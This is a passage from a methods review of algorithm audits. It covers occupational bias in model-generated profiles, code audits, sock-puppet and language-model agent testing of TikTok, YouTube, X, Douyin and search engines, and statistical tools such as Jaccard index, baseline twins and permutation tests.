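The repetition revealed something that a few samples per job would have missed. For most occupations, the models described nearly the same kind of person every time:

| Model | Share of profiles with the most common gender (median occupation) | Share with the most common race or ethnicity (median occupation) |
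|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral-medium | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89% | 62% |

In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, most of the profiles were of the sex that is in the minority in the real job, and in 20 of those 27 most were women. Women are 23% of American chefs, but between 59% and 100% of the chefs that the models described. They were 85% of the software developers that Gemini described, against 20% in the workforce. Van der Linden and colleagues attribute these reversals to efforts by the models' developers to make the output more diverse, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from the output alone. Gemini's profiles had the most realistic spread of races, yet 99.9% of the housekeepers it described were Hispanic.

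Averaged over all models and jobs, the share of White workers in the models' profiles was 31 percentage points lower than in the labour statistics, and the share of Black workers was 9 points lower. The share of Hispanic workers was 17 points higher and that of Asian workers 12 points higher. Part of the shortfall in White workers comes from the benchmark. The official figures also count Hispanic workers in a racial group, usually White, whereas the models gave fewer than 1% of their profiles more than one label. A housekeeper whom the government would count as both Hispanic and White was therefore labelled only Hispanic. This double counting in the official figures is also why the four gaps add up to −11 rather than zero. It explains the shortfall in Black workers much less easily.

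Ten thousand repetitions make the estimate for one prompt very precise, but don't show how the system responds to other prompts. Van der Linden and colleagues used a single template and acknowledge that different wording might give different results. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, instead sent 75 different prompts to each of 13 image generators and collected one image per prompt. Contreras works for Aymara, whose testing software the study used and recommends.

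Men appeared in 93% of the images for stereotypically male jobs, 68% for jobs without a strong stereotype and 22.5% for stereotypically female jobs. Men hold 81% of the stereotypically male jobs in the United States and 84.5% worldwide, so the images for those jobs exaggerated the stereotype. But men hold 17% of the stereotypically female jobs in the United States and 20% worldwide, so the images for those jobs were slightly less stereotyped than the workforce. These results are more consistent with a general tendency to draw men than with Contreras's conclusion that the generators amplify stereotypes. The share of men ranged from 47% (Runway's Gen-4) to 73% (Recraft V3), but each generator's figure is based on 75 images or fewer and has a margin of error of about 11 points.

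Other recent audits also found large differences between image generators. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) used Finnish labour statistics as its benchmark. For jobs in which over 90% of workers are women, Ideogram drew women in 98% of its images and DALL·E 3 in 47%. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations.

### Reading the code

A code audit lets the auditor see the instructions that produce the output, but Sandvig and colleagues doubted that this would often expose discrimination. No platform's code is likely to contain a line that checks a user's race and then treats the user worse. A typical ranking program combines many variables into a score, and nobody can predict the ranking without knowing their values. If clicks explain the racial pattern in Sweeney's arrest ads, for example, an auditor who read Google's code without the click records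 would have found nothing wrong.

Reddit made most of its code public, but expert programmers still disagreed openly about what one part of the ranking formula did. They investigated partly by running data through the code and looking at the results, which is a query audit on a private copy. Reddit kept part of its voting code secret because spammers could have used it to manipulate the rankings.

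Researchers can learn how a system is designed by reading its code. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes a 2017 study of open-source news apps that worked out what data each app collected about its readers and how it used the data to rank articles. One app gave priority to what the reader had liked on Facebook. In a case that Australia's competition regulator brought against the hotel site Trivago, computer scientists examined the ranking algorithm and explained to the court which features counted most. With access to the code, an auditor can also check whether engineers' descriptions of a system in interviews are accurate.

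Code audits can also find faults that are hard to detect from outside. For example, a team of computer scientists, with help from public defenders and forensic specialists, examined the code of forensic DNA software used in New York and found an undisclosed function that discarded some of the data. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, this could increase the number of people whom the program wrongly included as matches to a sample. A defendant who saw only the result could not have known that the program had left data out.

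The DNA fault was an explicit instruction in a specialized program, and such programs are much easier to audit than the code of a large platform. In 2021, Bandy considered code auditing underexplored, even though more and more influential algorithms were open source.

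## Agent-based testing with simulated users

In agent-based testing, researchers run programs that act as users of a real platform, vary the programs in controlled ways, and compare what the platform shows each one. Video feeds and some search results depend partly on what a person has watched or looked up before. Auditors who study them need testers with a history, because a query from a clean browser shows only what the system gives a new visitor.

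In *Agent-based Testing*, Haim (2020) presented the method to journalism researchers as a systematic experiment that emulates how people behave online. He compared it with case studies, expert interviews and observation, and judged it one of the most promising ways around their limitations, such as the difficulty of recruiting people and getting reliable data. The article includes instructions for using ScrapeBot, a tool whose agents follow "recipes", which are lists of commands that a researcher writes for each website.

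An agent is essentially what the 2014 proposal called a sock puppet, although some reviews now classify that design as personalized scraping. Liu and colleagues use "sock puppet" for the type of audit and "agent" for each simulated user. "Sock puppet" tends to suggest an account with an invented identity, whereas an agent may be just an automated browser.

In agent-based modelling, the researcher programs the whole environment, including the users, the posts and the rule that ranks them, so the results follow from the researcher's assumptions. In agent-based testing, only the user is artificial. The two methods have become easier to confuse because researchers now use language models to simulate users in both.

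### The steps of a study

Researchers first choose the trait to vary. It can be part of the profile, such as age or location, or something the agent does, such as watching right-wing videos. They then build accounts that match in every other respect. For a study of web search, a fresh browser may be enough, but a phone app takes more work. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) gave every account its own Android phone, a common American name and an age between 22 and 24. They also faked each phone's GPS coordinates and gave it a matching network address.

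The auditor then trains the agents by giving each one a history. Liu and colleagues had each of their YouTube agents watch 40 videos, for up to 30 minutes each, from channels on one topic, such as the American political right. The topic's share of the homepage then rose, though never above half. Checking for this change is important because if the training had no effect, a later finding of no difference is uninformative. Some agents can skip the training to serve as a comparison group, as the politically neutral accounts on TikTok did.

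All the agents then do the same task at the same time, such as typing a query or scrolling through a feed, while software records what appears. Afterwards the researchers wipe the browser or phone, or open new accounts, so that one run does not affect the next.

Each condition needs several agents, because even identical ones can receive different results. Makhortykh and Urman (2020), in *The Great Randomizer*, used 200 agents to study YouTube's recommendations after videos about a 2019 far-right attack in the German city of Halle. Agents with the same viewing history and behaviour still received fundamentally different recommendations. With one agent per condition, the researchers could have mistaken that randomness for an effect of the videos.

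### Keeping conditions equal

Researchers need to keep conditions equal across agents, just as they do across scrapers. Google says two people may see different results for the same search for reasons that include location, language, type of device, past activity and which data centre responds.

Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman (2021), in *Scaling up Search Engine Audits*, describe how they tried to equalize conditions for hundreds of agents at once. Between February 2020 and May 2021 they collected data in 15 rounds of 20 to 720 agents each, covering eight search engines from the United States, Russia and China. Each agent was a Chrome or Firefox browser on a rented cloud machine. One browser extension ran the searches and another saved the pages.

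In the later rounds, every agent started its search on the exact minute. It typed the query, scrolled to the bottom of each results page, and went through the text, news, image and video results in turn. It then opened a dummy page, erased its cookies, cache and history, and loaded the next search engine. Ulloa and colleagues tried to keep each routine under four minutes and started a new one every seven minutes, so that an agent on a slow connection could catch up before the next query.

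Audits also need to account for location. Ulloa and colleagues cite an earlier audit which found that Google results differ more between people who are farther apart, so they rented machines in up to six regions and compared agents within and between regions.

Network addresses can also distort comparisons between search engines. If one machine always queries Google and another always queries Bing, any difference between their results could come from the engines or from the machines' addresses. Ulloa and colleagues solved this by having every agent rotate through the engines. Each engine also received fewer requests from any one address, so the agents ran into fewer captchas, the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors.

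Many agents failed to collect their data, and the failures were not random. In October 2020, 99% of the Firefox agents obtained text results from Google, but only 30% of the Chrome agents did, because Google detected the program more often in Chrome. The researchers later noticed that Chrome also performed badly when its window was not in front of the others. Yandex, a Russian search engine, allowed so few requests per address that the researchers collected only its first page of text and news results. In the round with 720 agents, the researchers' server could not receive uploads fast enough. About 95% of those agents saved Google's text results, but only 15% of the Chrome agents and 34% of the Firefox agents saved its image results.

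Ulloa and colleagues describe their coverage as consistently above 80%, which is true of many of the later rounds but not of these cases. Uneven losses can bias a comparison. For example, if Google blocks more agents in one region than in another, the remaining groups may have run at different times or searched for different terms.

Other failures produce data that look normal. Search engines sometimes changed the query, turning *protesta*, Spanish for "protest", into "protestant", so an auditor who did not check would have analysed results for the wrong word. The agents also erased their cookies after every search, so they had to deal with the cookie notice each time in countries where one appeared. A website redesign can break an agent as easily as it can break a scraper, so Ulloa and colleagues advise testing the software before every round and saving whole pages instead of selected parts.

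Data collection went well when everything worked, and in the most complete round 360 agents saved about 3,170 pages every seven minutes. But these agents had no history, so the researchers could compare search engines, regions and browsers but not measure how a user's past affects the results.

### Query wording and search history

Two people who disagree about immigration may get different Google results because they type different words or because Google personalizes the results based on their past searches. It is hard to separate these causes by observing real people, because someone who searches for the cost of asylum seekers today probably made similar searches last month. Researchers can separate them by giving an automated agent either person's search history and then having it type either person's query.

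In *It matters how you google it?* (2024), van Hoof and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam used agents to vary the query and the search history, then compared the sources and page features in Google's results. To choose queries, they could draw on a survey of 1,994 Dutch people, reported in *Searching differently?* (2024), which examined how different types of people word searches about immigration and climate change. Different queries led to substantially different sources, but personalization did not.

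If this is right, an auditor who chooses one neutral query for everyone removes the main cause of differences between users. Van Hoof and colleagues conclude that researchers should study people's choice of words instead of controlling for it. Ekström, Madison and colleagues (2023) also studied query choice in *The search query filter bubble*. They used human participants to study how people's ideology affects the political leaning of their results through the queries they choose.

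The finding about personalization is less secure because it depends on the agents' histories. A history that researchers assemble for an experiment is much thinner than a real person's years of searches, location records and clicks, and Google may respond more strongly to the latter. *Algorithmic Amplification of biases on Google Search* (2024) studied real people searching for information about abortion and found that both their wording and their histories contributed to the differences between people with opposing attitudes. The two studies covered different topics, so they do not directly contradict each other. Both support the importance of wording, but it remains unclear how much a real person's history matters.

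### Cheap phones on Douyin

In *New Digital Divide Shaped by Algorithm?* (2024), Shi and Li used agents to test whether Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, recommends equally trustworthy health videos to richer and poorer users. Since agents have no income, Shi and Li used the price of the phone as a stand-in, with cheap models representing users of low socioeconomic status. They measured the proportion of recommended health videos that were authenticated.

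Douyin recommended a smaller proportion of authenticated videos on the cheap phones. The gap shrank when the agents on both types of phone followed the same strategy for watching authenticated videos. Douyin's recommendations therefore seem to depend on both the device and what the user watches, and a user with a cheap phone may be able to make up some of the difference by seeking out authenticated videos.

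Shi and Li infer that recommendation algorithms "actively perpetuate and exacerbate" discriminatory social structures, which is a stronger claim than their own statement that the result implies the "possible existence" of a new digital divide. A cheap phone may also have a smaller screen or an older operating system than an expensive one, and Douyin could be responding to one of these without estimating the user's income. The effect on the phone's owner is the same either way, but a company trying to remove the gap would need to know which feature causes it. To estimate the size of the gap for poorer people in general, researchers would also need to know which phones those people own and what they watch. Shi and Li have since used agents to study the diversity of news on the same platform, in *News Diversity Under Algorithms* (2025).

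### TikTok before the 2024 election

Feed audits can use far more agents than any hiring study had applicants. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) used 100,000 sock puppets in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. They found that YouTube recommended videos that matched each puppet's politics. As the puppets followed the recommendations further, a growing share came from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels, especially for right-leaning puppets. However, the recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme in ideology.

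Ibrahim and colleagues used far fewer agents on TikTok but ran each for a week. They opened 21 new accounts in New York, Texas or Georgia every week from 30 April 2024 until the presidential election that November. An account spent its first day watching up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels. For the next six days it watched whatever TikTok put in its main feed, "For You". Three neutral accounts a week, all in Georgia, skipped the first day of partisan videos.

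Of 567 runs, 323 succeeded, recording more than 280,000 recommendations. The success rate was 67% in New York, 54% in Georgia and 52% in Texas, where the successful runs came from only 18 of the 27 weeks. Comparisons between states therefore partly compare different weeks of the campaign. The main comparison is between the two parties' accounts and does not depend on comparisons between states.

The researchers classified the politics of the videos by giving the transcripts to three language models and taking the majority answer. They had transcripts for about 26% of the recommendations. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content that matched their side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the other side. Most of this imbalance came from videos attacking a party. Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos at a rate of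 14.2%, compared with 5.8% for Republican accounts and anti-Republican videos. The two groups saw videos praising the other party about equally often (2.9% and 2.3%).

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the imbalance arose because Republican videos were more popular. They built 48 models of what TikTok would have recommended if it had relied on visible measures such as likes, comments, plays and followers. The actual imbalance was larger than these models predicted, which makes popularity a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because TikTok also has engagement data that outsiders cannot see.

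The training videos are a bigger problem. The researchers matched Democratic and Republican channels on followers and likes, but 8 of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican ones were more often independent creators. If TikTok groups viewers by the kind of creator they watch, part of the imbalance could reflect differences between the audiences of politicians and independent creators. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say they cannot identify the mechanism behind the imbalance.

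### Agents that use a language model

The TikTok agents watched whatever came next, and most earlier agents followed similarly simple scripts. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model choose each agent's actions. They tested X (formerly Twitter) from 5 to 28 November 2024 using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from that year.

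They began with 14 personas and drew each one's age, sex, race, education and location at random, in proportions taken from census and survey data. Each persona also had a political type from a Pew Research Center classification. One was a Hispanic man aged 30 to 49 in Arizona with an associate's degree, whom Pew would class as "Ambivalent Right". They gave GPT-4o a written description of the persona with every post.

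The plan gave each persona 80 accounts in four groups of 20. For the man in Arizona, the first group had a matching profile, the second connected through Texas, the third gave a birth date that made the user at least 65, and the fourth had women's names. GPT-4o received the same description in all four groups, so it always acted as a middle-aged man in Arizona. If the groups then saw different posts, the profile was the cause. It is hard to isolate the profile's effect with real people, because a 70-year-old and a 30-year-old also behave differently.

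When an account was new, GPT-4o chose whom to follow from X's suggestions. After that, it reacted to one post at a time by liking it, following its author, opening the replies or ignoring it. It never posted anything. The researchers decided the rest, including when each session took place and which feed the agent read. Every account had eight sessions a day of about ten minutes each, four on X's algorithmic "For You" feed and four on "Following", which shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order.

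Of the 1,120 planned accounts, 826 got through X's sign-up checks, which left about 15 per group instead of 20. Half of them were active for 12 days or fewer. Together they reacted to about 243,000 posts. The table shows how much more or less common each kind of post was in the For You feed than in the Following feed:

| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Change in For You, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
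|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

The changes are relative, so a 39.2% increase in toxic posts means a rise from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%. The changes of −6.1%, −1.4% and −4.0% are consistent with no change. Right-leaning posts became more common for both groups, which fits a general tilt in the feed better than it fits tailoring to each user's politics. But the left-right comparison is based on only eight left-leaning and six right-leaning personas, and four of the eight had the same political type.

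The For You feed also includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, so the table compares two whole feeds and does not isolate the effect of X's ranking. All of the data come from new accounts in the weeks after a presidential election.

Changing the profile had little effect on average. Of 18 estimates for age, sex and location, two were statistically significant, and neither remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 estimates were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. From this and from joint tests across all the personas, Morosini and colleagues conclude that X responds to profiles, but in different directions for different kinds of user, so the effects cancel in the average. They call this analysis exploratory. One of the 14 location changes was from California to California, which gave X nothing to respond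 to because the researchers set location by state.

### Do the model's biases cancel?

GPT-4o does not behave exactly as the people described in the personas would. Morosini and colleagues argue that this does not matter for their profile experiment, because comparing a persona with itself cancels any additive bias. For example, a tendency to read too many replies would affect every group equally.

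The argument can be checked with a little algebra. Let H₀ be the share of toxic posts that a real person would see with the original profile, and H₁ the share with the altered one. The agent sees H₀ + b₀ and H₁ + b₁, where b₀ and b₁ are the amounts by which the model's unhuman behaviour changes the feed. The researchers measure the difference:

(H₁ + b₁) − (H₀ + b₀) = (H₁ − H₀) + (b₁ − b₀)

The first part is the effect on a real person, and the second is zero only if b₁ equals b₀. Suppose a real user's feed would contain 4% toxic posts with a young profile and 5% with an older one, a difference of one percentage point. If the model's behaviour adds two points for both profiles, the agents' feeds contain 6% and 7%, and the estimate is correct. But if it adds two points for the young profile and four for the older one, the feeds contain 6% and 9%, and the estimate is three points instead of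 one.

There is good reason to expect unequal biases, because a recommendation system responds to what the user does and the user then responds to the new recommendations. Once the profile has changed the first few posts, GPT-4o reacts to different material in the two groups. Any tendency it has to favour certain posts can then widen or narrow the gap day after day, even though its instructions never change.

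The study's conclusion also counts against the claim. The biases cancel only if the effect of a profile does not depend on how the user behaves, but Morosini and colleagues conclude that it depends on the kind of user. If X responds to an older birth date differently for a progressive persona and a conservative one, it may also respond differently for GPT-4o and for a person. This conclusion is uncertain because the profile changes also differed between personas. One moved from Arizona to Texas and another from Louisiana to New York, which could account for some of the variation.

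The agents reacted to almost the same share of posts in all four groups, between 62.5% and 63.7%. This supports the claim because it rules out large differences in overall activity as an explanation for the results. But the agents may still have reacted to different kinds of posts, or X may have weighted their reactions differently.

Even so, the experiment still works as a test of X. The researchers randomly assigned profiles within each persona, so any difference between groups beyond chance is an effect of the profile on accounts that behave like these agents. The biases need to cancel out only if the researchers want to apply the size of that effect to human users. They accept that GPT-4o's habits may have influenced the levels in the comparison of the two feeds, since only the For You feed adapts to what the agent likes and reads.

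### Realism and control

The usual objection to agents is that they may lack ecological validity, meaning that test results may not match what happens to real users. Agents have no real tastes or friends, and their histories are short. The TikTok accounts lasted a week, so they can reveal what the feed shows a newcomer but not what it shows someone who has used it for five years. Tests could understate personalization, because a feed may adapt less to a new account than to an old one, or overstate it, because an agent that watches 400 partisan videos in a day sends a much stronger signal than most people ever would.

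Language models make agents more varied but not necessarily realistic. On X, the agents opened the replies to 57% of the posts they saw and followed a new author only 13 times in about 243,000 reactions. They had been told to react to at least 20% of posts but reacted to 63%. They also judged each post without memory of earlier ones, so they couldn't grow tired of a subject as a person might.

Search agents have a similar problem. Ulloa and colleagues call their agents' actions "robotic" and point out that people do things the agents don't, such as resting the mouse on a result. Such actions may not affect what a search engine shows, but outsiders can't be sure without testing. Puschmann and colleagues (2025) note in *How affect shapes online information seeking about political actors* that one line of search research has generally been unable to take account of which results people click.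 An agent that scrolls to the bottom of every page records many results that most people never look at.

Researchers use agents because agents do only what they are programmed to do, and this control makes it possible to answer some questions that can't be answered with real users. Liu and colleagues defend their YouTube audit in this way. An earlier experiment had given volunteers a browser extension with a "Stop Recommending" button, which triggered one of YouTube's own buttons at random. Liu and colleagues grant that this field experiment had greater external validity than agents can achieve. But the volunteers could press the button on any video, so the experiment could not show how well each option worked for a particular topic. Some may also have kept watching similar videos or clicked YouTube's own buttons, which would have mixed up the experimental conditions.

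This is a good defence when the question is whether a platform responds to something. If Douyin recommends different health videos on two phones that are used identically, it responds to the phone or to something that goes with it, even if the viewers are artificial. The defence is much weaker when the question is how much of something people see. Democrats and Republicans may use TikTok differently, and Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately removed such differences. Their percentages therefore describe TikTok's response to a standard routine, and the imbalance among real users could be larger or smaller.

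Auditors can narrow the gap by basing agents on real people's behavior, such as the queries that Dutch survey respondents wrote, or by comparing the results with people's own reports. Ibrahim and colleagues compared their audit with a survey of 1,008 American TikTok users. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report an increase in content from their own side, which is consistent with the audit. But the sample was 55% Republican and not representative of the country. The survey also covered the 12 months from March 2024, including several months after the election, when the agents had stopped and the Republican victory could have changed what everyone was posting.

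## From differing outputs to a causal claim

During the Egyptian revolution of 2011, some people who searched the web for "Tahrir Square" got news reports of the protests, and others got links to travel agencies. The writer Eli Pariser used the example to warn that personalization isolates people in a "filter bubble". The difference alone doesn't show that personalization caused it, because a search engine can return different results to two people even if it has no data about either of them.

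Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues list the usual reasons why the same search can return different results in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), an extended version of their 2013 paper. Search engines update their indexes constantly, and the company may be running an A/B test. Results also vary by data centre and by location, which the search engine can guess wrong. Of 22 machines that the researchers rented from an Amazon data centre in Virginia, nine received results meant for the United Kingdom.

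*A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) proves more generally that, for any inputs and outputs an outsider has recorded, one can describe a system that would have produced the same outputs in the same order regardless of the inputs. An auditor with only black-box access therefore cannot be certain that a system used a piece of information. The auditor can only show that coincidence is an improbable explanation, which requires a comparison group and statistical analysis.

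### Baseline noise and identical twins

Baseline noise is the difference between the outputs a system gives to identical users at the same moment. To measure it, an auditor runs two identical accounts alongside a third that differs from them. The auditor then checks whether the third account's outputs differ from those of the identical accounts by more than the identical accounts' outputs differ from each other.

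Guha, Cheng and Francis, in *Challenges in Measuring Online Advertising Systems*, proposed measures for online ads that could withstand this noise. They set up one profile twice and a second profile once, and attributed a difference in ads to the profile only if it exceeded the difference between the duplicates. Tschantz and colleagues report that this method revealed that a profile of a gay man received many more ads for nursing schools. Someone looking for suspicious ads would probably have missed this, since nursing has no obvious connection with the profile.

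Hannák and colleagues included a duplicate in every experiment with simulated users. To test whether Google used the gender on a person's account, for example, they created one male account, one "other" and two female. All four searched under equal conditions, so any difference between the two female accounts' results had to be noise.

The treated account should differ from the twins in only one respect. Morosini and colleagues point out that sock puppet audits usually break this rule, because researchers create different types of user by making the accounts behave differently.

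Twins that run the same searches in the same order can get identical results even when earlier searches have contaminated both. Hannák and colleagues searched Google for "hawaii" and then, from Boston, for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters, and the results included the chain's shops in Hawaii. They call this influence of one search on the next the carry-over effect.

To find out how long the carry-over effect lasted, the researchers ran pairs of browsers. One searched for "test", waited, and searched for "touring", while the other searched only for "touring". When the wait was less than ten minutes, the two pages of results for "touring" shared seven of ten results on average, and the first browser's page included results about Turing tests. After ten minutes the effect disappeared, so they left 11 minutes between searches. They found no carry-over on Bing or DuckDuckGo.

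That interval applies to Google in the autumn of 2012, and a user's earlier activity may affect a video platform's recommendations for much longer. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube's recommendations in Kyrgyzstan, avoids the problem by using each simulated user only once.

### Measuring how far two lists differ

The simplest measure of similarity is the Jaccard index, the number of items that two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across the two lists. It is 1 if the lists contain the same items and 0 if they share none.

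Suppose a control account, its twin and a treated account each get ten results. The control and its twin share nine, which makes 11 distinct results (the nine shared ones plus one more on each list) and an index of 9/11, or 0.82. The treated account shares only seven with the control, which makes 13 distinct results and an index of 7/13, or 0.54. The excess difference is therefore 0.82 − 0.54 = 0.28. Without the twin, an auditor might attribute the whole gap between 0.54 and 1 to the treatment, even though the index for the twins is also below 1.

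The Jaccard index ignores the order of items, which matters in a ranking, so *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (Yan and Wu, 2026) also uses an edit distance. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions, replacements and swaps of neighbouring items needed to turn one list into the other, divided by the length of the list. If two top-ten lists differ only in the order of the first two results, their Jaccard index is 1 and their edit distance is 1/10.

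A swap of the ninth and tenth results also gives 1/10, although far fewer people would notice it. *You can't see what you can't see* (2019), a study of Google's personalization, describes rank-biased overlap, a measure that accounts for people's attention to the top results. It compares the top result on each list, then the top two, the top three and so on, and averages the overlaps with weights that shrink further down. A swap at the top leaves no overlap in the first comparison, while a swap at the bottom doesn't affect the first eight.

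Each measure needs its own baseline. Hannák and colleagues had two identical browsers run 120 searches on Google every day for a week. The browsers received almost exactly the same results, with an average Jaccard index of 0.998, but not in the same order. The researchers measured order with Kendall's tau, which is the share of result pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite order, and equals 1 when the orders match. The identical browsers averaged 0.88, so a tau of 0.88 between a man's results and a woman's would not be evidence that gender affected the order.

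### How much Google personalized its results

To measure personalization for real people, Hannák and colleagues paid 200 Americans with Google accounts to let a web page run 80 searches in their browsers. The searches passed through the researchers' server, which sent each query at the same time from two newly created control accounts. Results differed 11.7 percentage points more often between a real user and a control account than between the two control accounts. On Bing, with 100 users, the gap was 15.8 points.

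These are averages over positions on the page and over queries. The top results changed least on both search engines. This may be partly because one new result in third place can push down everything below it, changing several positions at once. On Google, the most personalized queries included shop names, such as "gap" and "home depot", but also "greece" and "human rights", while "what is gout" hardly varied. The researchers found that most of the differences in the most personalized results came from location. People who searched for a chain store were shown its local branches, even though every request reached Google from the same IP address.

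The Google comparison has a flaw. Google's encrypted site rejected searches sent through the researchers' server, so the real users searched the unencrypted site while both controls used the encrypted one. Comparing the two controls can't reveal the effect of that difference. In a pilot test, an encrypted and an unencrypted browser had a Jaccard index of 0.95 and a tau of 0.79, against 0.998 and 0.88 for two encrypted browsers. Hannák and colleagues concluded that encryption mattered less than noise. That is true of the order of the results (tau) but not of which results appeared (Jaccard), where there was almost no noise. Some of the 11.7 points may therefore be due to encryption rather than the user. The figure could also be too low, because Google switched off some kinds of personalization on its unencrypted pages.

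The experiment with real users shows that Google's results varied, but not which facts about a person affected them. The researchers used simulated accounts to find out. Being logged in changed the order of the results, and searching from another state changed which results appeared, with an average Jaccard index of 0.91 (equivalent to one different result on about every second page). The researchers found no effect of age, gender, browser or operating system.

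Searching, clicking and browsing like a member of a demographic group for a month made no measurable difference either. In the most extreme test, each account ran 24 news searches a day for 30 days and clicked on one news site, such as Fox News, whenever it appeared. The site rose no higher in that account's results than in those of an account that never clicked.

Hannák and colleagues note that they can detect personalization but can't show its absence, since they may not have tried the right feature or query. Tschantz and colleagues also prove that a system can pass any finite series of tests and still use the information when it receives an input that nobody tried. Still, the null results on history count against a strong filter bubble in Google's results at the time. Northeastern University's Algorithm Auditing Research Group later studied the partisanship of Google's results and found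 no evidence that personalization created filter bubbles, although partisanship varied a good deal with the query and the position on the page.

### The permutation test

One pair of twins gives only one sample of the noise. An excess difference of 0.28 may mean that the treatment had an effect, or that these twins happened to be unusually alike. Auditors need several accounts in each group and a way to calculate how often chance would produce a gap that large.

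Tschantz and colleagues recommend the permutation test. Suppose an auditor creates six accounts, chooses three at random to visit websites about cars, and then counts the car ads each account receives. The treated accounts get 9, 8 and 6, and the controls get 5, 3 and 2. If the visits had no effect, each account would have received the same ads in either group, so the auditor can reassign the labels "treated" and "control" and recount. There are 20 ways to choose three accounts out of six, all equally likely because the original choice was random. Only the actual choice gives the treated group as many as 23 ads, so the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the visits have no effect, is 1/20, or 0.05.

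If the best control had received 7 ads instead of 5, a second assignment (9, 8 and 7) would have produced a more extreme result than the real one, and the p-value would have been 2/20, or 0.10.

The number of accounts sets a limit on how strong the evidence can be:

| Accounts in each group | Possible assignments | Smallest p-value, one-sided | Smallest p-value, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
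| 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

The one-sided column applies if the auditor predicted the direction of the effect, such as more car ads for the treated accounts. The two-sided column applies to similarity measures, which have no direction. Swapping the labels of two equally sized groups leaves the average similarity between them unchanged, so every assignment has an opposite with the same score. Researchers conventionally require a p-value below 0.05, which is impossible with three accounts per group, even when the groups don't overlap at all. Tschantz and colleagues calculate that the p-value for Guha and colleagues' design, which uses three profiles, can never be lower than about 0.17.

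The test requires that the accounts start out alike and that the auditor assign the treatment at random. It doesn't require a theory of how ads or search results vary, which is useful because they vary strangely. When Tschantz and colleagues reloaded a news page 200 times in two browsers, each browser got certain kinds of ad for a while and then others.

That clumping makes it a serious mistake to count ads instead of accounts. Fifty ads in one browser are much weaker evidence than one ad in each of fifty browsers. Tschantz and colleagues demonstrated this in 20 separate runs by comparing groups of five browsers that they had treated identically. At the 5% level, a sound test should produce about one false positive in 20 runs. Three permutation tests each produced one, while the chi-squared test, a standard method that in this case treated every ad as independent, produced 12.

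Sweeney had used a chi-squared test on her arrest ads, but her use of it was easier to justify because she treated every search as a new visitor. Tschantz and colleagues' main reservation is that she didn't report the order in which she searched the names, and Google's behaviour may have changed during the month.

### Accounts that affect each other, and many outcomes

Simulated users compete for the same ads. Tschantz and colleagues compared a browser running alone with one running alongside seven others that were collecting ads from the same page. In all four repetitions, the browser running alone received a wider variety of ads, for example 37 different ads compared with 25.

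Many statistical methods assume that accounts don't influence one another. The permutation test remains valid even when they do, because if the treatment has no effect on any account, it doesn't matter how the accounts influence one another. The size of an effect is harder to interpret. Suppose an advertiser can afford only 100 ads in a day and the treated accounts receive 90 of them. The controls then see few, partly because the treated accounts have used up most of the ads, and the gap is wider than it would be if each group had run alone.

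Testing many outcomes is a more common source of error. An auditor who checks 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). The auditor can reduce this risk by choosing one outcome in advance or requiring stronger evidence from each test. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies every p-value by the number of tests.

A measure chosen in advance can still miss a real effect. In the runs where half the browsers had visited car websites, two of the permutation tests detected the effect 18 times out of 20. A third test never detected it, because it recorded only whether a browser had received any car ad, which was too crude to separate the groups. Tschantz and colleagues advise running a pilot study to pick the measure, then testing it on new data.

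Yan and Wu had to deal with noise and multiple tests when they examined whether TikTok shows people different comments according to their politics. In April 2025 they collected the comments on 65 videos about the 2024 American election, using nine accounts trained on left-leaning channels, eight trained on right-leaning ones and five with no history. For each video they ranked all pairs of accounts by how much the comments shown to the two accounts differed. They then checked whether pairs from different groups ranked higher than pairs from the same group, and compared the result with 1,000 random reshufflings.

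All the accounts saw nearly the same comments. On most videos their order didn't depend on the group either, but on more than a quarter it differed clearly more between groups than within them. Yan and Wu picked out 14 videos with strong effects, all with p-values below 0.01. In 65 tests, we would expect fewer than one such result by chance, so these are unlikely to be false positives.

Yan and Wu had, however, dropped three accounts whose feeds didn't show the intended politics, and removing accounts after assigning them can make the groups less comparable. A difference in order also doesn't mean that TikTok put congenial comments first. Yan and Wu could examine that on only five videos, all from the public affairs channel C-SPAN, and the results were mixed.

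### Job ads for simulated men and women

*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014; final version 2015) used these methods to look for discrimination in Google's ads. Google's Ad Settings page let people see and edit what Google had inferred about them, including their gender. The researchers' program, AdFisher, opened new browsers and randomly set the gender to male in half of them and female in the other half. Each browser visited 100 websites about employment and then collected the ads that Google placed on the *Times of India* website.

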